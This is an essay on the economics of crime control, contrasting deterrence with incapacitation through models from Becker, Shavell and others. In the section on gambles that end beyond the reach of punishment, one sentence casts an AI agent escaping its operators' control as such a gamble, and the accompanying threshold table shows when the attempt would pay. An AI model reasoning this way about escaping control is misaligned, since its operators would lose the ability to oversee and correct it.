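# Incapacitation versus deterrence when no feasible penalty outweighs the gain

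## Two ways a penalty can prevent an offence

Legal systems penalise offences largely to reduce their number, and a penalty can do this in two ways. The threat of two years in prison may be enough to stop a burglar from committing a burglary. If it is not, and the burglar is caught and imprisoned, the sentence prevents further burglaries because a person in a cell cannot break into houses. Lawyers and economists call the effect of the threat deterrence and the effect of the confinement incapacitation. The legal economist Shavell (2014), in *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation*, makes the same distinction between the threat of imprisonment and actual imprisonment.

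A prison sentence normally both deters and incapacitates, and for an ordinary burglar it may matter little which effect prevents the offence. It matters a great deal when the offender stands to gain more than any court could take away. Even certain punishment then fails to deter, but imprisonment still incapacitates the offender as well as before.

### Deterrence

To deter an offence is to prevent it by threatening a penalty that makes it not worth committing. Economists turn this into a comparison. Write *b* for what the offender gains from the act, *p* for the probability that the penalty will follow, and *D* for the loss the penalty causes the offender. The product of *p* and *D* is the expected sanction, and the offender goes ahead when

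*b* > *p* × *D*.

*Deterrence and Incapacitation Models of Criminal Punishment* (Miceli, 2009) gives the example of an offender who has only $2,000, regards each month in prison as a loss of $500, and has an even chance of conviction. The penalty is a $2,000 fine and a year in prison. The offender's loss if convicted, *D*, is therefore $2,000 plus twelve times $500, or $8,000, and the expected sanction is half of that, $4,000. This is enough to deter an offence that would bring in $3,000, but not one that would bring in $5,000.

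Different penalties can produce the same expected sanction. In *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law*, Posner (1985) shows that the expected sanction is $1,000 for a certain fine of $1,000, a one-in-ten chance of a $10,000 fine, or a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 million fine. These are equivalent only for someone who is risk-neutral, meaning they value a gamble at its average payoff. People who dislike risk fear the rarer, heavier penalty more. In an example from Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, a 20 percent chance of losing $1,000 deters such a person more than a 40 percent chance of losing $500, although the average loss is $200 in both cases.

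Deterrence depends on the offender's own estimates of *p* and *D*. Sverdlik (2022), in *Deterrent Punishment in Utilitarianism*, stresses that people act on the probabilities they believe in, as buyers of lottery tickets do. A burglar who badly underestimates the police multiplies *D* by too small a *p*, and a harsher statute does not deter a burglar who has never heard of it.

### Incapacitation

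Shavell defines incapacitation as preventing a class of undesirable acts by barring a party, which can be a person or a firm, from an activity that would allow the party to commit them. Prison is the familiar form, but the definition also covers measures other than imprisonment. For example, a state can prevent the accidents a driver would have caused by revoking the driver's licence, or prevent a restaurant from serving spoiled food by closing it.

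This definition does not include the offender's decision. As Miceli points out, the theory of incapacitation takes the rate of offending as given, and the only question is whether society does better to hold the offender or to let them go. The theory therefore does not depend on the comparison between *b* and *p* × *D*. Detention prevents a person from offending whether they would do it for a dollar or only for a million.

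Prison stops inmates from harming people outside it, but Sverdlik notes that they can still hurt guards and other inmates. Incapacitation always applies to a particular set of acts and may leave others possible. It also tends to prevent harmless acts, as when a driver kept off the road loses safe journeys along with dangerous ones. A fully successful threat is much cheaper. In Shavell's 2014 model, complete deterrence leaves the prisons empty, and the state pays only for the policing that keeps the threat believable. Whether the benefits of incapacitation outweigh its losses and expenses in a given case is a separate calculation.

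The two methods work under almost opposite conditions. Deterrence needs an offender who knows of the threat and weighs it, and an enforcer who can impose the threatened loss. Shavell gives two cases where the enforcer cannot: a judgment-proof offender, who has too few assets to pay a fine, and an offender so old or ill that no prison term can be long. The penalty must also depend on the act, because someone who expects the same punishment either way has no reason to refrain. McCallion (2025), in *Grand Strategy*, notes that deterrence therefore requires an implicit assurance that the adversary will not suffer if it holds back, whereas most writing on deterrence between states, including The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015), concentrates on what the defender can do to an attacker.

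Incapacitation works even on people who are ignorant of the law, indifferent to it, or not rational at all. It requires control over the offender or over something the offence requires, and that control has to last as long as the danger does. It also reaches only the people the enforcer actually holds, whereas a threat reaches everyone who hears of it.

The two effects are distinct but can reinforce each other. A burglar given a long sentence suffers in prison and also loses the proceeds of the burglaries they would have committed in that time, and Shavell counts that second loss as part of the deterrent. In the 2014 model's main example, a crime is worth 10 to the offender, each period in prison is a loss of 20, and the sentence lasts two periods. The suffering alone comes to 40, which would deter a young offender once the chance of capture reached one in four. But prison also prevents a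 second crime worth 10 that would otherwise have gone unpunished, so the total loss is 50 and a chance of one in five is enough.

### Rehabilitation and deterrence by denial

Two other kinds of prevention are easy to confuse with these. One is rehabilitation, which Shavell defines as an induced reduction in a person's propensity to commit undesirable acts, whether through a programme such as education in prison or through the person's own reflection. A deterred burglar still wants the jewellery, and an incapacitated one may too, but a rehabilitated burglar wants it less or not at all. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Sverdlik classes vocational training as reform, but it works partly by making honest work pay better, which changes how the offender weighs crime against the alternative and may leave their character unchanged.

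The other related concept is deterrence by denial. The term comes from Glenn Snyder, an American scholar of nuclear strategy, who contrasted it with deterrence by punishment around 1960. *Beyond deterrence* (Zilincik and Sweijs, 2023) traces to him the distinction between threatening an aggressor with punishment far greater than anything it could win and arranging forces so that its attack will probably fail. The American Interest describes denial as making the target harder to take, harder to keep, or both. Either way, the defender reduces the adversary's capacity to succeed so that the adversary, though still free to attack, decides there is no point.

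Denial reduces the expected gain and leaves the penalty unchanged. If an attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the offender goes ahead only when *q* × *b* is greater than *p* × *D*. In the earlier example, an expected sanction of $4,000 could not prevent an offence worth $5,000. If better security cuts the chance of success to 60 percent, the expected gain falls to $3,000, which is less than the expected sanction. Denial has another advantage, which Zilincik and Sweijs also take from Snyder: the forces meant to discourage an attack can still help fight it off, whereas a threat of punishment that fails to dissuade does nothing to protect the target.

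Military writers also use "denial" for something stronger. Zilincik and Sweijs distinguish four kinds, the first of which, "capability elimination", leaves the adversary unable to use a certain form of force. Their examples include the Allied commando attacks on heavy-water plants during the Second World War, which were meant to sabotage the German nuclear programme. Such a raid is a form of incapacitation, because it aims to make a bomb impossible to build whether or not the adversary still wants one. "Deterrence by denial" is best kept for cases where the adversary could still try but chooses not to.

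### A door, an ankle tag and a licence

Everyday devices do not always fit neatly under these headings. A locked front door is mostly deterrence by denial. A burglar sees a heavy lock, decides the chance of getting in is too low, and walks on. Some burglars will try the lock anyway and give up after ten minutes. The lock stopped them but did not deter them, because they had already decided to offend. But it would be odd to say that the door incapacitated them, because they can still burgle the house next door, and incapacitation removes a class of offences rather than one target. The word would fit if every house had a door that no burglar could force, because the whole class would then disappear, and it also fits a lock on a cell door, which keeps the prisoner from burgling any house.

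An electronic ankle tag verifies where the wearer is at specified times, according to *Electronic monitoring of offenders* (2017), a guide from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. This may raise *p*, the risk of getting caught. It may also raise the effort of offending, since a wearer who hopes to go undetected might first have to remove the tag. But the tag doesn't physically stop anyone from leaving the house, so it belongs mainly with deterrence.

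The larger of the two reviews behind the guide covered 33 studies and pooled the 17 that gave enough information. It found that tagging had no statistically significant effect on crime overall. Four of the 17 studies showed significant falls in reoffending and two showed significant rises. The three studies of sex offenders found a significant decrease. The original studies held too little information to test how the tag reduces reoffending when it does. However, the reviewers found that results depended largely on the agency that responds to breaches, as one would expect of a device that only reports. If officers could reliably reach the wearer before the offence, the tag and the officers together would begin to incapacitate.

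A suspended driving licence is Shavell's own example of incapacitation outside prison, but it fits the category poorly. A suspension takes away permission to drive and leaves the driver with the car, the keys and the skill. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators' *Best Practices Guide to Reducing Suspended Drivers* puts the share of suspended drivers who continue to drive at approximately 75 percent. Those who stop presumably do so largely because driving while suspended carries its own penalty, which is deterrence. The figure does not prove that suspension is useless, since about a quarter stop and some of the rest may drive less, but suspension depends on the driver's compliance. Closing a restaurant is closer to incapacitation, because a restaurant can hardly trade in secret. Shavell's definition still holds if "barring" a party means making it unable to act, rather than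 only recording a prohibition.

### From Bentham to Becker

In *The Rationale of Punishment*, the English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham lists three ways to stop a known offender from offending again: take away the physical power to offend (incapacitation), take away the desire (rehabilitation), or make the offender afraid (deterrence). He separates all three from general prevention, the effect of the punishment on everyone else who might be tempted. He argues that general prevention should be the main purpose of punishment, and that the offender's suffering serves mainly as an example to others.

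*Of the Properties to Be Given to a Lot of Punishment*, a chapter of Bentham's 1789 *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, includes a few paragraphs on disabling the offender. Bentham calls this property "disabling efficacy" and thinks a punishment can disable an offender completely, and far more certainly than it can reform one. He objects that there is usually no sure way to disable people from doing mischief without also largely disabling them from doing good to themselves or others. He sees a less harmful option for offences that depend on a position. Someone who abuses a trust can forfeit it, and someone who abuses an occupation can lose the liberty to practise it. Shavell's licence case, two centuries later, is an example of the same approach.

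Economists have mostly studied deterrence rather than incapacitation. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) describe the economic study of law enforcement as essentially dormant from Bentham until 1968, when Gary Becker published a highly influential article on crime and punishment. Several hundred articles followed. Becker dealt only with deterrence, as Shavell observes, and a 1997 survey of the theory of law enforcement did not address incapacitation.

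This neglect left the theory in conflict with how courts actually sentence, as Miceli explains. If fines and prison deter equally well, and fines cost society almost nothing while prison is expensive, then courts should fine offenders up to the limit of their wealth before jailing anyone. Courts use prison far more often than this implies. They may do so partly to treat rich and poor alike, so that the rich cannot buy their way out of jail. But laws that imprison certain repeat offenders for life after a third conviction are hard to explain unless legislators also want to incapacitate them. Shavell's work is one exception to the neglect, and the 2014 model explicitly allows for an offender whom even certain life imprisonment would not deter.

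## When no feasible penalty can deter

A threat deters when *p* × *D* is at least as large as *b*, so it seems that an enforcer could deter anyone, even if the police catch few offenders, by punishing those few more heavily. This reasoning comes from Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the 1968 article that revived the economics of law enforcement. Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Raising the chance of conviction requires police, judges and equipment. Becker cites estimates that American authorities in 1965 spent about $500 on each reported major felony and about $2,000 for each person arrested. A large fine costs little more to impose than a small one, so a state can save money by hiring fewer police and raising the fines.

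Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of a $4,000 fine with a 25 percent chance of detection, which produces an expected fine of $1,000. If the state raises the fine to $10,000 and lets the chance of detection fall to 10 percent, the expected fine is still $1,000 and the state spends less on police. The state can keep raising the fine and reducing detection in this way only until the fine equals everything the offender owns.

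### Where the exchange stops

Write *M* for the maximum feasible sanction, the largest loss that an enforcer can in practice and in law impose on a given offender. Even if every conviction brought a loss of *M*, the threat would deter only if the probability of punishment were at least

*b* / *M*.

Suppose that *M* is 1 million. Deterring an offence worth 400,000 to the offender then requires a 40 percent chance of punishment. Deterring one worth 5 million would require a 500 percent chance, which is impossible, so the offender goes ahead even if punishment is certain. This absolute failure of deterrence occurs whenever *b* is larger than *M*.

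The calculation assumes that the court cannot take the gain back. Polinsky and Shavell make the same assumption in their 2005 survey and admit that it often does not hold. A thief who still has the stolen 5 million when the police arrive can lose all of it plus 1 million of their own. The thief then profits only by escaping, so a five-in-six chance of capture is enough to deter. The absolute failure therefore applies to gains that nobody can recover, such as money already spent or the satisfaction of revenge.

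Deterrence can also fail in practice when *b* is well below *M*. Shavell calculates from American statistics of around 2000 that prison followed about 42 percent of reported murders, 25 percent of reported rapes and 8 percent of reported thefts. If *M* is 1 million, a 42 percent chance of punishment deters gains of up to 420,000, but an 8 percent chance deters gains of only up to 80,000. A theft worth 400,000 would go ahead, although a 40 percent chance of punishment would have prevented it.

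The state could close that gap if it were willing to pay. Stigler (1974) observes in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that with enough policemen, the state could identify almost every speeding car. He takes the pursuit of the great English train robbers and of Martin Luther King's assassin as a sign that few crimes by sane people could escape detection if the police were tenacious enough. But such enforcement would be enormously expensive, and Stigler expects societies to approach it only for crimes of enormous importance.

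Deterrence can fail in practice even when little is at stake. Shavell imagines a person with $5,000 who would gain $100 from an act that carries a 1 percent chance of punishment. A fine that takes everything the person owns gives an expected sanction of only $50. A 2 percent chance would be enough, so deterring this person depends on whether doubling the chance is worth the expense to the state.

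Legal writers have often treated these two problems as one. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that scholars have used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof injurer" as synonyms, and propose distinguishing injurers who escape from injurers who cannot pay. The difference matters for policy because more detectives help against someone who would otherwise escape, but not against someone whose gain is larger than *M*.

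### What limits the penalty

A fine cannot take more than the offender has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that firms as well as individuals can be judgment-proof. A company with assets of 1 million that might cause 10 million in damage can lose only the 1 million, so it has too little reason to spend on safety. Larger companies own more, but they can also cause larger accidents, and they can sometimes structure themselves so that claimants cannot reach most of their assets.

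Legislators can require anyone who enters a risky business to hold a minimum of assets or buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that either requirement can shut people with few assets out of worthwhile activities. Compulsory insurance tends to reduce risk if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but it weakens the incentive to take care if they cannot. Legislators can also penalise the dangerous act without waiting for any harm. If an act has a 10 percent chance of causing $1,000 of damage, Shavell explains, charging $100 every time someone does it gives the right incentive, and many more people can pay $100 than $1,000.

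Shavell names four factors that determine whether a state can rely on fines alone: the offender's assets, the chance of escaping punishment, the private gain from the act, and the expected harm. Low assets, a high chance of escape and a large gain make the fine needed to deter more likely to exceed what the offender owns. The greater the expected harm, the more it is worth spending on a sanction stronger than a fine.

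For murder, all four factors count against fines. Shavell notes that the median American household headed by someone under 35 had a net worth of less than $9,000. With a 42 percent chance of conviction and imprisonment, a fine that took all of it would be an expected sanction of at most $3,780. Shavell supposes that the murder rate would "mushroom" if such a fine were the only threat, because many murders are probably worth more than that to the murderer. This is his main explanation for why societies pay for prisons.

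Prison raises *M* for people without money, but only as far as their remaining years allow. Lengthening a sentence may also add less deterrence than the extra years suggest, because people care less about distant years. In *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence*, Polinsky and Shavell (1999) calculate that for someone who discounts the future at 10 percent a year, doubling a sentence from five years to ten increases the loss by only 62 percent. By the same formula, even an endless sentence would be at most eleven times as bad as its first year.

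A similar limit applies if most of the harm comes from having gone to prison at all, through humiliation and lost job prospects. In another of their examples, the first year is a loss of 200 and each later year a loss of 10. A ten-year sentence totals 290 and a twelve-year sentence 310, so 20 percent more prison adds about 7 percent to the threat. They also consider prisoners who find each year harder than the one before. For them, deterrence rises more than in proportion to sentence length, but the number of years they have left to live still limits the threat.

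Courts and legislatures usually stop well below these physical limits. Many people believe that punishment should be proportional to the gravity of the act, regardless of how hard offenders are to catch. As Shavell notes, a fair fine for littering might seem to be $10 or $20, even if deterrence requires $200 because litterers are rarely caught. Some legal systems also cap prison terms by statute, though a legislature can raise that cap, unlike the limit set by an offender's lifespan. *A Law and Economics Perspective on Terrorism* (Garoupa, Klick and Parisi 2005) reports that the longest prison term under Spanish law was usually thirty years, and forty in exceptional terrorism cases.

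### Marginal deterrence

Even where the law allows the maximum penalty, using it for a smaller crime leaves no heavier penalty to deter a larger one. Many offenders choose between the two, and the law can influence that choice only if the larger crime carries a heavier expected sanction. Economists call this effect marginal deterrence. In Stigler's examples, an attacker who faces execution for either a minor assault or a murder has no legal reason to stop at assault, and a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000.

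Suppose again that the maximum is 1 million. Kidnapping carries a penalty of 400,000, kidnapping and killing the victim carries the full 1 million, and the police catch half the offenders in either case. Killing the victim therefore adds 300,000 to the expected sanction. After a wave of kidnappings, the legislature raises the penalty for kidnapping alone to 1 million. Fewer people now kidnap, but those who still do face no additional penalty for killing the victim, who is the only witness.

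Shavell notes that if the steps between penalties are large enough to matter, the penalties for lesser crimes may be too low to deter them. So for all but the worst crimes, a sensible legislature would set the penalty some way below *M*, and some people whom *M* would have deterred will offend.

The police can restore part of the difference by pursuing the worse crime harder. Shavell suggests putting more resources into catching kidnappers who kill, and Garoupa and colleagues make a similar point about terrorism, where the heaviest penalty may already be execution. Stigler concludes that both penalties and the chance of punishment must rise with the seriousness of the offence. Once the penalty has reached its maximum, only the chance of punishment can rise, and it cannot go above 100 percent.

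### Punishing people whom no threat would have stopped

If someone's gain exceeds *M*, the threat of punishment won't deter them, but punishing them still costs money and causes suffering. Shavell describes an act that does harm of 1,000 and is worth 200 to an offender on whom the heaviest sanction would inflict a loss of only 100. He concludes that, for purposes of deterrence, it is best not to punish this person at all. Incapacitation may still justify prison if holding the person prevents enough harm to outweigh the expense and suffering. Shavell (1987), in *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, concludes more generally that if courts had perfect information, the best system would never impose a sanction, because it would threaten exactly the people a threat could stop, and all of them would obey.

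Real courts cannot tell who is deterrable. In another of Shavell's examples, an act causes harm of 100 and the heaviest possible sanction is a loss of 50. Some people would gain 40 from the act and others 70, and the court cannot tell them apart. A sanction of 40 deters everyone in the lower group, but everyone in the higher group offends and is punished. Each person deterred spares society a net loss of 60, the harm minus the person's gain, and each punishment causes a loss of at least 40. If we ignore the expense of running the prison, the threat is worth making if there are more than two deterrable people for every three who are not. A penalty can therefore be justified even if most of the people who suffer it could not have been deterred.

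### Gambles that end beyond the reach of punishment

Unlike in the cases so far, succeeding at a crime sometimes protects the offender from punishment. Plotters who overthrow a government, for example, gain control of the courts that might have tried them if they had failed. An AI agent that could put itself beyond its operators' control might face a similar gamble.

Let *q* be the probability of success, *G* the value of the prize, and *D* the loss from the punishment that follows failure. The attempt brings *G* with probability *q* and costs *D* with probability 1 − *q*, so it pays on average when

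*q* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × *D*,

which rearranges to

*q* > *D* / (*G* + *D*).

The right-hand side is the lowest chance of success at which the gamble becomes worth taking. If the prize is equal to the penalty, it is 50 percent. It falls quickly as the prize grows, and a penalty one-tenth heavier does little to raise it:

| Size of the prize | Chance of success above which the attempt pays | The same, with a penalty one-tenth heavier |
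|---|---|---|
| Equal to *D* | 50% | 52.4% |
| 10 times *D* | 9.1% | 9.9% |
| 100 times *D* | 0.99% | 1.09% |
| 1,000 times *D* | 0.10% | 0.11% |

With a prize worth 1,000 times the penalty, an offender with a 5 percent chance of success is far above the threshold. To deter this person by severity alone, the state would have to make the penalty about 53 times heavier, which is impossible if the penalty is already near *M*. It could instead reduce the chance of success to below 0.1 percent, but a cut of at least 50-fold may be very hard to achieve. Still, better defences can keep lowering *q* towards zero, whereas penalties have a ceiling.

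The state also cannot make up for a limited penalty by punishing more reliably, because the formula already assumes that every failed attempt is punished. If half of those who fail escape punishment, the threshold in the last row of the table drops to about 0.05 percent. Once every failure is punished, the state can make punishment more likely only by making success less likely, which means relying on deterrence by denial.

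Stigler describes a milder form of the problem in ordinary crime. If each offence carries a chance *p* of detection, the chance of at least one conviction over *n* offences is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 10 percent per offence, ten small thefts carry a 65 percent risk of conviction, while one theft ten times as large carries only a 10 percent risk. Criminals therefore have a strong incentive to make rare attempts on very large sums. This incentive is offset because the police search harder for people who commit large crimes and owners guard large sums more closely. Stigler gives the example that Fort Knox is harder to enter than a liquor store.

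The last row of the table is an extreme case for a human offender. *G* and *D* measure how much the outcomes matter to the person, and to most people a billion dollars doesn't matter 1,000 times as much as a million. Few prizes could matter 1,000 times as much as losing one's freedom for life. But someone devoted to a cause may value its victory that highly, and would then find the gamble worth taking even if it was very unlikely to succeed.

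### The dying offender and the suicide attacker

An offender is undeterrable only in relation to a particular offence. One of Shavell's cases is a person dying of a disease. If that person has six months to live and no savings, no court can make them serve more than six months, so they may well commit a murder that matters more to them than those months of freedom. Illness lowers *M*, but not to zero. The months may be precious because they are the last, and the prospect of spending them in a cell could easily put the same person off shoplifting. A dying person with savings and children has more to lose, since a fine paid out of the estate reduces what the children inherit.

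The suicide attacker seems a purer case. Garoupa and colleagues observe that suicide bombers do not fear jail and have too few assets for a fine to matter. An attacker who succeeds is dead, so a court can punish only those who fail. Even then, a person who wants to die as a martyr may regard execution as a reward, and a higher chance of it would make the attempt more attractive.

Garoupa and colleagues doubt that the wish for martyrdom goes this far. Someone who wanted only to die for the cause could charge at a well-guarded target with a weapon, without planning anything. Since terrorists do plan, they presumably care more about doing damage. Prison or execution would prevent further damage, so heavier or more likely punishment should still deter them somewhat. This argument is persuasive for a terrorist who hopes to strike repeatedly, but weaker for one who intends to die in the first attack.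 If caught, such a person mainly loses the attack itself, and that loss is nearly the same whether the sentence is twenty years or life, so good security threatens the attack more directly than a severe sentence does.

It is uncertain how many terrorists think this way. Garoupa and colleagues report that nobody had measured terrorists' preferences, and that governments suspected terrorists care about ordinary punishment as much as other criminals do. They also suggest that penalties that lower a terrorist's standing among supporters could work better than harsher conventional ones. Such penalties would threaten something the attacker still fears to lose.

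Their main reply is that a suicide attacker seldom acts alone. Supporting organisations usually have extensive funds, and most of their members are not suicide bombers and do care about going to prison. Fines, confiscation and jail can therefore deter the people who recruit, pay and shelter the attacker. The laws they survey already do this. American law allowed prison terms, in some cases for life, for giving a terrorist material support. Spanish law punished people who informed a terrorist organisation about potential victims or helped its members escape. An Israeli law of 1994 prohibited payments to the families of suicide bombers, which reduces what attackers can expect their families to gain.

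Garoupa and colleagues go further and consider making whole groups or families pay for an attack by one of their members. Relatives may know of a plan long before the police do, and this liability would give them a reason to stop it. Ancient societies often held clans responsible in this way. The proposal rests on an analogy with companies' liability for their employees, not on evidence that it has prevented attacks. The strictest version would punish people who knew nothing. Garoupa and colleagues mention softer versions, such as exempting families who report a suspect relative, and warn that group liability may push terrorists towards activities that their families cannot easily observe.

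Threats against helpers also prevent only attacks that need help. Threatening an organisation's treasurer can hinder a bomber who depends on the organisation for explosives and money, but not an attacker who can find both a weapon and a target alone.

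## When incapacitation is worth its cost

Threats cannot deter an attacker who needs no help and fears no penalty, but the state can still lock that person up. Prisons are expensive and prisoners suffer in them, so economists have asked when confinement prevents enough harm to justify the expense and suffering. Their simplest answer covers people who do not respond to threats at all. Later models include people whom a threat could deter, but only at great expense.

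### Comparing harm with the cost of custody

Shavell set out the basic rule in a 1987 article, and Polinsky and Shavell restate it in their 2005 survey. Let *h*(*t*) be the harm that a person of age *t* would do in a year if free, and let *c* be the cost of holding that person for a year. The state should hold the person for as long as

*h*(*t*) > *c*

and release them once the harm falls below the cost.

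Shavell puts the cost of American prisons in 2000 at about $24,000 per prisoner per year. At that price it is worth holding a burglar who would otherwise do $40,000 of harm a year, but not one who would do $10,000. If these amounts never changed, the first burglar should stay in prison for life.

People tend to commit fewer crimes of many types as they get older. Suppose a burglar would do $54,000 of harm at age 20 and $2,000 less each year after that. The harm falls to $24,000 at age 35, so a burglar convicted at 20 should serve fifteen years. If the same burglar were convicted at 34, he should serve one year, and if he were convicted at 40, he should serve none.

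Polinsky and Shavell point out that the best term is zero until the harm reaches the cost of custody, and then jumps. Suppose two 20-year-olds would offend at a steady rate until 40 and then stop, one doing $23,000 of harm a year and the other $25,000. Under this rule, the first would go free and the second would spend twenty years in prison. The jump is this large because the harm stays level for so long. If it started to fall at once, as the burglar's does, someone just above the threshold would serve only a short term.

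A court that cannot tell these two people apart will sometimes imprison the wrong one. Under the rule, this mistake is minor because holding the less dangerous person wastes only $1,000 a year. Polinsky and Shavell leave the prisoner's suffering out of the calculation for simplicity, so that figure does not include the harm to someone mistakenly held for twenty years.

The chance of capture does not appear in the rule. A state that catches few burglars needs heavier penalties to deter them, but the decision to incapacitate a burglar depends on what that burglar would do if free, however likely the arrest was. How well the burglar responds to threats doesn't matter either. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of people who commit crimes while enraged. Threats have little effect on them, so deterrence may justify only a light sentence, but they may be dangerous enough to justify a long one.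 Shavell gives the opposite example of a retired embezzler, who will never handle other people's money again, so prison can be justified only as a warning to others.

For incapacitation, the chance of capture determines how many dangerous people the state holds. More police catch more of them, so the state should keep adding police until the last dollar spent prevents only a dollar's worth of harm, after subtracting the cost of custody. This weakens Becker's case for combining few police with very heavy penalties, because a severe sentence for one robber does not stop another who is free and undeterred. Shavell suggests that a state might need to catch at least 20 percent of robbers to incapacitate enough of them. If it caught that many, it could probably deter the others with much less than the maximum sentence.

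The cost of custody should also include whatever good the prisoner would have done outside. Kan (1996), in *Corporal Punishments and Optimal Incapacitation*, extends Shavell's analysis to crimes that involve only one "undeterrable organ". Kan argues that prison cannot be the best response to such crimes, because it also disables the person's productive capacities. Few readers will accept corporal punishment, but the same reasoning supports milder measures. Barring a dishonest accountant from handling clients' money prevents the same frauds as prison does, and leaves the accountant free to do other work.

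### A model with both threats and confinement

The basic rule takes the offender's behaviour as fixed. Shavell's 2014 model, which appeared in a journal the following year, lets people respond to threats as well. Everyone in it lives for two periods, youth and old age. At the start of each period, anyone who is not in prison decides whether to commit a crime. The model uses these quantities:

- *b* is the offender's gain from a crime and *h* is the harm to the victim, which is always larger than *b*.
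- *d* is the prisoner's loss from one period in prison, and *k* is what that period costs the state.
- *p* is the chance that the police catch an offender, and *E*(*p*) is what the state must spend on policing to achieve it.

A sentence begins in the period of the crime, so a life sentence lasts two periods for a young offender and one for an old offender. The police never arrest an innocent person, and someone who gets away with a crime in youth does not face punishment for it later. The state tries to minimise the sum of three costs: *h* − *b* for every crime, *d* + *k* for every period someone spends in prison, and *E*(*p*).

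An old person who faces a period in prison refrains if *p* × *d* is at least *b*, which means *p* must be at least *b*/*d*. A young person who faces life in prison would, if caught, spend two periods there and lose the chance to commit a crime in old age. If the state does not punish the old, that later crime is worth *b*, so the total loss is 2*d* + *b*. The young person therefore refrains if *p* is at least *b*/(2*d* + *b*).

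Shavell's main example sets *b* at 10 and *d* at 20, which puts the two thresholds at 20 percent and 50 percent. The best sentences depend on where the chance of capture falls:

- **At 50 percent or more,** the state can deter everyone. Nobody goes to prison, and the only expense is policing.
- **From 20 percent up to 50 percent,** the state can deter the young but not the old, whose life sentence is too short. It should threaten the young with life and leave the old unpunished, because imprisoning the old would be expensive and prevent nothing. Each person then commits one crime.
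- **Below 20 percent,** the state can deter nobody, and the only possible reason to imprison anyone is to incapacitate them.

In this last range, the state can hold a young offender for both periods at a cost of 2(*d* + *k*). This prevents the crime that the person would have committed in old age, which saves *h* − *b*. Incapacitation is therefore worthwhile if

2(*d* + *k*) < *h* − *b*.

The state pays for two periods of prison to prevent one crime, because the young offender has already committed the first crime when the sentence begins. As in the basic rule, the condition does not include *p*. What *p* determines is how often the state makes the saving. If nobody is deterred and the state imprisons the young offenders it catches, the total cost per person is

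*E*(*p*) + 2(*h* − *b*) − *p* × [(*h* − *b*) − 2(*d* + *k*)].

The first two terms are the cost of policing and the cost of two crimes per person. The last term is the chance of capture times the net saving from each capture.

### Confining people whom a threat could have deterred

Shavell completes the example with a prison cost *k* of 5 and a harm *h* of 100. Holding a young offender for life then costs 50 and saves 90, so incapacitation is worthwhile. He supposes that policing costs 1 for a 10 percent chance of capture, 88 for a 20 percent chance and 179 for a 50 percent chance. The table breaks down the cost of each policy per person:

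| Chance of capture | Who refrains | Crimes per person | Net harm of crime | Prison | Policing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 2 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 180 |
| 10% | Nobody | 1.9 | 171 | 5 | 1 | 177 |
| 20% | The young | 1 | 90 | 0 | 88 | 178 |
| 50% | Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 179 | 179 |

The cheapest policy is to catch one young offender in ten and imprison that person for life, even though better policing would deter everyone. A threat works only if the chance of capture is high enough, and spending that fails to raise it that far deters no one. Each capture, by contrast, prevents a crime however rare captures are. Shavell considers this result his main contribution, because writers had usually justified incapacitation only for people whom nothing could deter.

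The example proves that such a case can exist, but not that it is common. It depends on policing costs rising from 1 to 88 as the chance of capture goes from 10 to 20 percent, and even then incapacitation is better by only one point. Shavell notes that if the 20 percent chance cost 80 instead of 88, deterring the young would be best, at a total cost of 170. Incapacitation has the lowest total cost in the example but leaves 95 percent of the crimes in place, and a public that wanted much less crime would have to pay slightly more.

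The case for incapacitation also disappears as crimes become more serious. Shavell shows that if the harm *h* is large enough, the state should always deter everyone it can, because the harm from tolerating some crimes outweighs the savings on policing. If the harm in the example rises from 100 to 1,000 and policing costs stay the same, the total cost is 1,887 with incapacitation, 1,078 with deterrence of the young, and still 179 with deterrence of everyone.

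### People whom prison does not deter

Shavell classes people as undeterrable if their gain from a crime, *b*, is greater than 2*d*, the disutility of spending their whole life in prison. He finds that the state should imprison young offenders in this group for life if the incapacitation condition holds, and otherwise punish nobody in the group.

Suppose that a crime is worth 50 to the offender and does harm of 200, while *d* is still 20 and *k* still 5. Life in prison is a loss of only 40. Suppose too that offenders compare their gain only with the prison term itself, so that they offend whatever the chance of capture. Each crime does net harm of 150, and holding a young offender for life costs 50, so each capture saves 100. Let the cost of policing be 100*p*², which makes each additional arrest more expensive than the last. The total cost per person is then

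300 − 100*p* + 100*p*².

The total cost is lowest when *p* is 0.5. A little more policing saves more than it costs only when *p* is below that level. At 0.5, the total is 275, down from 300 with no enforcement, and consists of 225 in harm from crime, 25 for prison and 25 for policing.

The improvement is small because half of the offenders escape and because prison cannot prevent a person's first crime. The number of crimes per person falls only from 2 to 1.5. Even if the police caught everyone, it would fall only to 1, and policing would then cost 100, which would bring the total back to 300.

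### How losing future crimes adds to the threat

Shavell calls the extra deterrence that comes from losing future crimes an "incapacitative enhancement". Its size depends on how profitable those crimes would be. If the state can deter people in old age, a young offender has no later crime to lose, and only the suffering in prison deters him. If the state lets the old offend without punishment, a young offender also stands to lose the full gain *b* from a later crime. Leniency towards old offenders therefore strengthens the threat against young ones. This illustrates the mechanism, but an enforcer could hardly adopt it as a policy, since it would mean promising people an unpunished crime later if they behave now.

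The enhancement can even deter some of the people whom Shavell classes as undeterrable, a possibility his analysis of that group leaves out. In the example above, the offender loses 40 from life in prison and gains 50 from the crime. But an offender who looks ahead to a second, unpunished crime would also lose the 50 from that crime if caught for the first, for a total loss of 90. By Shavell's formula, such a person refrains in youth once the chance of capture reaches 50/90, or about 56 percent. Policing at that level costs about 31, nobody goes to prison, and each person commits one crime. The total is about 181, far below the 275 under incapacitation. The earlier result therefore holds only for offenders who do not look that far ahead.

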